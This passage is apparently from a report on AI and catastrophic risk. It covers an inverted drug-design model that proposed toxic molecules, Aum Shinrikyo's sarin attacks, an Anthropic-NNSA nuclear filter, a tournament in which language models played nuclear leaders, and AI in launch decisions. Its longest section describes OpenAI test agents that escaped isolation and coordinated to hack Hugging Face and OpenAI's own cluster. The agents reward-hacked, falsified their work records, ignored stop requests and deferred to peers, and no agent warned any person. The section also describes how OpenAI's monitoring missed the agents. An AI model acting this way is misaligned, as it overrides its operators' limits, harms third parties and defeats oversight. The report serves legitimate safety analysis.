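A chemical weapon, unlike a virus, doesn't multiply after release, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make and spread more of it. AI might help an attacker invent a new poison or produce a known one. An experiment with drug-design software gives some evidence about invention. The best-known case of attempted production is a Japanese cult that tried to make nerve agents in the 1990s, without AI.

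### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to propose molecules that might work as medicines. Its model normally gives a lower score to molecules that it predicts will be toxic. When a team at the company reversed this scoring to favor toxic molecules, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. These included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents known, and many similar structures that the model predicted would be even more toxic. A member of the team described the experiment at an arms control conference in 2021, as *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* recounts, and Fabio Urbina and colleagues published it in March 2022.

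The team made none of these molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect drug-design software, but did not establish how toxic any of the new molecules are. The reappearance of VX suggests that the scores tracked real toxicity, but nobody has tested the predictions for the new molecules. The experiment also didn't show that anyone could manufacture them, store them or get them to victims. Urbina and his colleagues were experts using their own software, so their speed is little evidence of what a novice could do.

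Even with a correct prediction, an attacker would still have most of the work to do. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 40,000 molecules was as deadly as predicted and practical to make. The attacker wouldn't know which 400 these were, and would have to make each molecule to test it. At one a week, testing the whole list would take nearly 800 years. A more accurate model would shorten the search, but existing nerve agents are already deadly enough for any terrorist's purpose.

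A new molecule might be more useful for avoiding controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, but suppliers, customs officers and detectors rely heavily on lists of known ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the convention. A 2026 report by its advisers, *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that thousands of chemicals related to known agents may be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. DNA suppliers face much the same problem with redesigned proteins.

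### Aum Shinrikyo's difficulties with production and delivery

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had advantages that few terrorists have. It had hundreds of millions of dollars, university-trained chemists and its own land near Mount Fuji, and the police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. By 1993 its chemists could make small amounts of the nerve agent sarin. The cult then built a factory meant to produce about 70 tonnes.

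The factory never worked properly. Leaks made workers ill, neighbours complained about fumes, and the cult produced kilograms of sarin instead of tonnes. In June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were hearing a case against the cult. The attack killed seven people within days, but the judges survived. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock to hide the evidence.

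That March, expecting a police raid, the chemists hurriedly made a small, impure batch. Members released it on five subway trains by a crude method that spread it poorly. Thirteen people died. Hendrycks and colleagues describe all 5,800 injuries as serious, but according to counts from the time, only about 50 people were in severe or critical condition, and most of the others had mild symptoms or none. By those counts, one of the worst chemical attacks by terrorists only narrowly passes California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

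It's hard to say how much a modern chatbot would have helped. Poor purity and poor delivery limited the death toll in Tokyo, and better advice might have improved either, though haste was also to blame. Advice would have done less to hide the factory. Large-scale production needs a building, equipment, chemicals and workers, all of which neighbours and police can notice. Governments can deal with these problems because they don't have to hide from their own police. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013 without help from AI.

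### Developers and the OPCW on chemical risk

AI developers usually assess chemical and biological weapons together. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers both, so knowing that a model has reached it, in the company's judgement, isn't enough to tell how much the model would help with chemistry alone. OpenAI also has a single category for both. In July 2025, as a precaution, it began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in that category, but the harm it discussed was biological. No laboratory trial like the one in Cambridge seems to have tested whether AI helps novices with chemistry.

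The OPCW held a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024, and its working group on AI started in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's March 2026 report concludes that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It does not estimate by how much, and its evidence comes from published research and invited experts, not from tests of people using AI.

Much of the concern in the OPCW report is about automation. Some AI tools work backwards from a molecule to plan how to make it. "Cloud laboratories" carry out experiments that customers order over the internet, and in "self-driving" laboratories AI also chooses the next experiment. Someone who combined these services could, in principle, have a molecule designed and made without touching a chemical. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment might then see only part of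 what was going on.

Automated laboratories would help an attacker most with skilled laboratory work. They would help less with producing large amounts, the problem that defeated Aum Shinrikyo, because laboratories built for experiments normally produce small amounts. The working group also notes that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings, although commercial versions are spreading.

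The group suggests that companies offering these tools verify their users, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. It recommends that the OPCW keep a list of such companies, paying particular attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. It also recommends that the OPCW develop a list of warning signs, which could include repeated questions about banned chemicals with no legitimate reason, or the use of anonymous connections for sensitive work. These signs only help if someone can see them, and nobody can when, for example, a person runs an open-weight model at home.

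The recommendations in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) are mostly about monitoring, training and persuasion. Hotchkiss and Mousannif stress that the group stuck to scientific questions and left politics to the OPCW's director-general and member states. Under the group's proposals, the OPCW would raise awareness among companies but would have no power to make them check their customers.

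AI could also help inspectors. Many detectors identify a substance by comparing its signal with a library of known signals, so they work poorly on chemicals that nobody has measured. AI can predict the missing signals. This would be useful for the nerve agents that governments added to the convention's strictest list in 2020, since little information about them is public. But according to the report, an attacker who understood an AI-based detector might design a molecule that it would classify as harmless.

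The group also wants the OPCW to use AI to look for ways to make known agents from uncontrolled chemicals, so that it can find gaps in the rules before an attacker does. The results would be dangerous if they leaked before governments had closed the gaps.

### Help with building a nuclear weapon

A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and almost any terrorist plan would fail because the group couldn't get enough of either. Producing them takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, and governments guard the existing stocks. Smugglers have occasionally been caught with such material, but usually with far less than a bomb needs. AI software can't make these materials, and nobody can order them from a supplier the way biologists order DNA.

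Design knowledge has long been a weaker barrier than access to fissile material. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. AI might greatly shorten that time, but a group would still need the material to build a weapon.

A government that already has nuclear plants could gain more from AI. Its engineers could use AI to help run simulations, fix equipment or find foreign suppliers, and the time saved might matter if other countries were trying to stop the programme. It also has its own experts and could run an open-weight model in secret, so safeguards on commercial chatbots would probably do little to slow it.

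Anthropic has nevertheless built a filter for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's warheads. The two had worked together for more than a year when the company announced the filter in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The filter has to distinguish, for example, a student's question about reactors from an attempt to learn how to make a weapon. Much of the knowledge needed to draw that line is secret, so a company would struggle to do it alone.

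FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and that the partners tested the filter on more than 300 invented prompts. The agency then checked the filter's classifications. Anthropic says the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary testing and is already in use on conversations with Claude.

At 96% accuracy on 300 prompts, the filter made about a dozen mistakes. Their effect on safety depends on whether the filter missed dangerous questions or flagged harmless ones. Real users include far more students than would-be bomb makers. If a million people asked harmless nuclear questions and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, reviewers would have 10,000 harmless conversations to check. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, which would be useful because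 a person whom Claude refuses can try another chatbot.

Radiological weapons are easier to build than nuclear weapons and much less destructive. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. In many places, hospitals and industry hold such material under lighter guard than the material for nuclear bombs. An attack would probably kill few people beyond those hit by the explosion, but decontaminating a city centre could cost more than $1 billion. In 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, and four people died. An attacker's main difficulties are getting the material and surviving long enough to use it, and a chatbot offers limited help with either.

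### AI in warning and launch decisions

The nine nuclear-armed states have about 12,000 warheads between them, so AI could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe without helping anyone build a new weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington in February 2026. The specialists noted that AI is already part of some systems that support nuclear forces, and identified eight kinds of use: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing them.

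The risks differ greatly between these uses. Engineers can check a missile part if an AI system wrongly predicts when it will wear out, but a president may have only minutes to decide what to do if a system wrongly reports an incoming attack. The participants regarded research as one of the less risky uses and decision support as potentially extremely risky. Some wanted a firm rule against any use that weakens existing fail-safes.

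False alarms are dangerous because real attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm only once every 27 years, or about a 1 in 10,000 chance each day. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in a million each day, about 99% of the system's alarms will be false. It would therefore be a mistake to trust an alarm just because the system is nearly always right.

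In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. A better AI system might have avoided that mistake but made another, and Petrov might have found it harder to overrule a system with an excellent record.

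One panellist at the Washington meeting argued that slowness can prevent a war, because it gives diplomats time to talk and leaders time to reconsider. But armed forces generally want AI so they can act faster. The Federation of American Scientists points to the US Defense Department's "AI-First" strategy, which treats adopting AI as a race. AI could also affect decisions indirectly, because a government that feared an enemy's AI could find its hidden missiles might feel pressure to use them before losing them.

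Other uses of AI could reduce the danger. The federation recommends starting with maintenance, helping to verify arms control agreements, and finding software flaws in nuclear systems. It warns that such tools may gradually be used for more sensitive jobs. For example, a program that began by sorting satellite images might be recommending targets after a few upgrades.

### Nuclear crises between language models

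*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with something more aggressive, and the opponent wasn't told it was an accident.

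The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are nuclear weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

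Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the percentages for tactical use come to 32 of 42 sides. All-out war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the accident rule had raised an already extreme choice to the maximum.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minor compromise to complete surrender, and no model chose one in any game. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

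GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike when time had almost run out. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would probably have concluded that it was too passive. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

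These results are weak evidence about how real leaders would behave. Unlike the models, a leader who starts a nuclear war may lose their family, country and life. Real leaders also have advisers who argue with them and officers who may refuse an order. Every game produced a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat, and accidents in the games could only make matters worse. The tournament had no human players for comparison, so it can't show how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

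The tournament is more informative about the risks of using such models as advisers, but the models played leaders and might be more careful if asked for advice. All three are also older than the models available now. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on a wider range of problems, including escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments considering a model as an adviser would need to test the exact system they planned to use, under time pressure and with faulty information.

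### RAND's study of nuclear war and extinction

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its researchers hypothesised that no scenario would conclusively show this to be possible, then tried to disprove their hypothesis. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

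Michael Vermeer, who led the work, gives the reasons in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and even fires in the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects a war using every warhead to be cataclysmic but to leave survivors who could rebuild.

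According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, RAND also concluded that AI could not "at present" cause anyone to use nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. RAND says this could change if governments built AI into the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, or if AI gained unauthorised access to the systems involved. Either would make nuclear war more likely without changing the reasons for expecting survivors.

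The study describes another route to nuclear war that doesn't depend on connecting AI to nuclear systems. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, AI could spread false messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, or feed them false technical data. A person would still make the decision and the safeguards on the weapons would still work, but the decision would be based on false information. To start a nuclear war this way, AI would have to falsify several independent sources of information, which is a strong protection as long as the sources really are independent.

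Vermeer's team considered only threats to the whole human species. It concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. A nuclear war requires much less, and a faulty warning and a frightened leader might be enough to start one. Even a single warhead on a city could kill more than 50,000 people, a thousand times the 50 in California's definition.

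The death toll of a large nuclear war would depend heavily on nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and disrupt farming around the world for years, according to the National Academies. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023) says the severity of these effects is a matter of legitimate scientific uncertainty, and criticises the US government for ignoring the issue. RAND's finding on extinction would probably hold across much of the range of possible severities, but billions of lives could depend on how severe the effects are.

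RAND also warns, as quoted in The Sociable, that a much smaller population would be less able to survive the next catastrophe, and that an attacker might use an engineered disease and nuclear weapons together. Its finding is therefore more reliable for a nuclear war alone than for a nuclear war followed by another disaster.

### Commitments to human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia and the other four nuclear-armed states joined neither statement. Both statements are political promises, with no inspections and no penalties for breaking them.

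The American, British and French pledge is broader because it covers both a decision and the information behind it. A promise that covers only the final order would allow AI to produce the warning, rank the options and recommend one, leaving a person a few minutes to approve or reject it. But the pledge doesn't define which actions are "critical". A government could argue that software that filters radar signals doesn't perform a critical action, even if it determines what the president sees.

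In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists said governments still needed to set explicit limits on AI in launch decisions. It also suggested special tests for AI in nuclear systems, including tests of how well people and AI work together under pressure. In May it proposed adding independent reviews and records that investigators can check afterwards. The federation expects progress through small steps such as shared norms and regular talks, because nuclear treaties are a poor model for a technology that private companies develop. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but they would struggle to check which software a rival runs in its command centres.

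AI companies could refuse to let customers use their models in launch decisions, and participants in the Washington meeting wanted them to do so voluntarily. Governments may resist, as the Defense Department did that same month in its dispute with Anthropic over the company's safeguards. A government could also use an open-weight model or train its own, so a company's refusal would restrict only the customers who need its models.

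## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI had asked them only to solve hacking exercises. Nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas people chose the targets in the three hacking campaigns of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

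Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

### From impossible tasks to an attack

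The exercises came from a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a flaw. The agent must use that flaw to reach a hidden piece of text, which it submits as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off the filters that normally block hacking and relied on isolation instead. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

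Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't let anyone reach the text. ExploitGym's developers didn't intend this, but they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the programs.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, and their isolation failed within about a day. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents, probably no more than 6% of those OpenAI had launched, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

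The agents quickly worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without using the flaw, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the text and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Although OpenAI's version made no such check, the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the one they expected.

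The agents organised themselves to do this. One agent with a large computing allowance took over the notes of the agent that had posted the first message, then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of whom passed on parts of their work. The agents developed ways to claim a job, ask others to stop or veto a plan. These didn't always work, and agents sometimes ignored requests to stop or overwrote each other's files.

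On 10 July, one agent obtained access to several Hugging Face accounts. Early the next morning it found a way to extract private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Of the about 700 agents that took part, roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

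Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator control of one of its research clusters.

### What the agents were after

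Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test's scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They were looking on Hugging Face for records of other attempts at the test, or even part of the scoring system. At first, the agents had appeared to be stealing the answers, when Forlini (2026) reported in July, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions.

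The evidence is the reasoning these models write before they act, which may not reveal everything that drives them. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and list every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
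| Useful infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The original story was more incomplete than wrong. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions were the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

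Wijk and colleagues also conclude that agents joined because they were inclined to help their peers. Only 21 of the 100 gave that as a reason, so the table only weakly supports this conclusion. The agents' behavior elsewhere on the message board is better evidence. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help others. Coordinators looked for agents with little computing allowance left and pressed them to take part. One agent that still had a very large allowance hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own prospects were poor.

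Agents usually knew that the attack was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment. One agent justified carrying on by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others deferred to messages from agents that had no authority over them. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, then went ahead once another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

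### Few refusals and no warnings

Refusals were rare, though nobody has published a full count. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack joined it, so at most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with something else. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided to stay out entirely because the activity was malicious. OpenAI quotes two that "walked away", one of which called the attack "clearly unethical".

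The 90% figure applies to agents that had mostly been given impossible tasks, had found the message board and had spent hours there working on ways to cheat. It doesn't measure how many agents would join an attack they came across during ordinary work.

Some objections did have an effect. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Both were using a computer that the group had already broken into. The models seem to have learned some specific limits, such as not deceiving strangers by email, without applying the broader principle that would have kept them out of other people's computers.

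No agent warned a human. The investigators had an AI model search all roughly 1,300 transcripts for attempts to do so, and it found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided it wasn't its job to report exposed login details. Others saw no obvious way to reach anybody and didn't look for one. Some instead reported their concerns on the message board, to the agents carrying out the attack.

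This weakens the hope that when a company uses many agents at once, some will report the others. A company relying on such reports would at least have to give agents an easy way to contact a person and train them to use it. These agents apparently had neither, so the incident is poor evidence of what they would have done with both.

### Altered records

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that misstate what an agent did or what result it got. Wijk and colleagues found only small, easily spotted tests among the altered entries. They found no agent that had rewritten the earlier part of its record, though many aimed to.

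The agents did this to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people. But a person reviewing the transcripts would have read the same false entries. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors use a different record.

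The agents discussed all of this openly in their written reasoning and showed no sign of trying to disguise it. Investigators of a future incident may not have such open reasoning to read.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 more, including some duplicates. The final set covers a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board, so the description of what happened there is fairly complete.

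The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages between agents in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators also agreed not to examine how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They couldn't run the research model that led the attack.

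OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what the investigators published, and it limited them to 30 word-for-word extracts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they made some judgement calls in drafting partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their findings.

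The most unusual limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The model made mistakes that its users didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

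These problems affect the message count less than other findings, because simple software can count the messages in a file. The table of motives and the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people both depend on the model's judgement. If the model judged the agents too charitably, they may have behaved worse than the investigators think.

### How Hugging Face found the intruders

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several signals and flagged a break-in. The company didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. The main intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

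Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of about 160 an hour for four and a half days. Forlini reports that most of them failed, but an attacker that can try again almost immediately doesn't need a high success rate.

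Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The safeguards on commercial models had slowed Hugging Face's response, while OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters for the agents that attacked it. Hugging Face doesn't want companies to remove these safeguards, but it advises defenders to prepare a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

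The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and login details, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they only simulated it.

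The attack was nowhere near a catastrophe by California's standard. But many companies build products on models downloaded from Hugging Face, and a malicious attacker might have used similar access to try to reach those companies. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

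### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and late that month an OpenAI team saw one doing this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking the same hacking test and using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

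On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service they were misusing. OpenAI investigated, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The leaders responsible for that response hadn't realised how much the agents were communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected. The attack on OpenAI's internal network set off the company's own alarm two days later. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

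OpenAI also has AI monitors that check agents' written reasoning for misconduct, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI tested the monitors afterward, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had already seen the message board twice without stopping the agents. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

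### Reward hacking as a cause

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In OpenAI's best-known example, from about ten years ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to earn points by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in its high-scoring attempts more likely. If a task has no honest solution, the model can only earn a reward by cheating. OpenAI tries to remove broken tasks from training, but says it can't be sure of catching every one at the scale it works on.

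OpenAI found that this had happened to the research model that led the attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. As one of the model's training runs went on, agents searched for hidden files and probed off-limits systems more often. So before ExploitGym, agents already had a habit of attacking whatever kept them from a good score.

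The tasks that agents discussed on the message board support this explanation. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board.

The agents already had the answers, though, and nothing they could have found at Hugging Face would have raised their scores. They were acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer. A developer therefore can't prevent such attacks merely by making sure they go unrewarded, because an agent may attack if it wrongly expects a reward.

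Reward hacking alone doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances in order to help other agents. OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating carried over from training in which agents could use an official tool to share work on one task. That seems likely, but Wijk and colleagues weren't allowed to investigate it. If OpenAI is right, two useful traits, persistence and teamwork, helped turn ordinary cheating into an attack on another company.

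### Halfway to a takeover, or bad security?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a much more alarming interpretation in a personal essay that week. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent tampering with the test of its own work, while this one involved more than a thousand agents working on projects that outlasted individual agents and trying to cover their tracks. She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to run a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company.

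She gives the most weight to the facts that look least like ordinary cheating, such as the self-sacrifice, the transfer of work from one agent to a successor, and the fact that no agent warned a person. The later attack on OpenAI's own network also fits her interpretation, because agents with administrator control of an AI company's machines have some of what they would need for the hidden operation she describes.

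Other facts fit her reading less well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and neither account has evidence that they sought lasting power. Some accepted the end of their own runs, whereas agents attempting a takeover would presumably try to keep running. They also made little effort to hide from people. Cotra answers that they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. This is a reasonable concern about future agents, but "more than 50%" is still an impression, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The remaining part may also be much harder.

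Many security specialists saw a more familiar failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons are old ones, to isolate anything that runs untrusted code and to monitor login details closely. It treats the attacker's speed and independence as new, but not its techniques. Familiar security failures explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them. OpenAI had turned off filters, left supposedly isolated agents connected to a shared service and restarted the tests without understanding what had gone wrong the first time.

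OpenAI has some evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. In a test it built afterwards, a model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use. The research model that led the attack had been locked away by then, so the test presumably used a different one. A hundredfold drop among the 700 attackers would leave about seven. That might be too few to organise anything, although two agents made most of the key breakthroughs at Hugging Face.

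Reward hacking better explains why the agents attacked a company after they escaped, which poor security doesn't explain. It also explains why they focused on the scorer and didn't try to destroy anything. OpenAI draws on both explanations and calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled agents.

The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face occurred repeatedly, though the attack itself may fairly be called an "outlier". Agents had been setting up message boards since May, and after OpenAI erased one in July they created two more within hours of each other, apparently independently. On 19 July a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Other companies have also reported agents breaking out of tests.

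Some critics were more concerned with how OpenAI presented the incident. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company's first statement was publicity first and an apology second. He also pointed out that hacking is generally a crime only when done knowingly, a condition that may not be met when a company's agents attack a target it never chose. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

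OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and is working on both isolation and training. Better isolation would be enough if the agents attacked only because a badly run test gave them the opportunity. If they would look for such opportunities elsewhere, developers also have to change what the models try to do. One way to find out would be to test newer models that OpenAI has trained to report a broken task and stop. The test would give them impossible tasks and a realistic but harmless way to escape. The result would be more convincing if outsiders ran the test and the models couldn't tell they were being tested.

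## From misbehaving agents to loss of control

Within two weeks and at modest cost, people stopped the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. For a similar incident to end in catastrophe, the agents would need the ability to do great harm and to survive attempts to correct them. They would also need a disposition to act that way and an opportunity to do so, such as weak monitoring or access to important systems.

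Those are the conditions for a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems act against people. People could also lose control gradually, without any system acting against them.

### Handing over decisions

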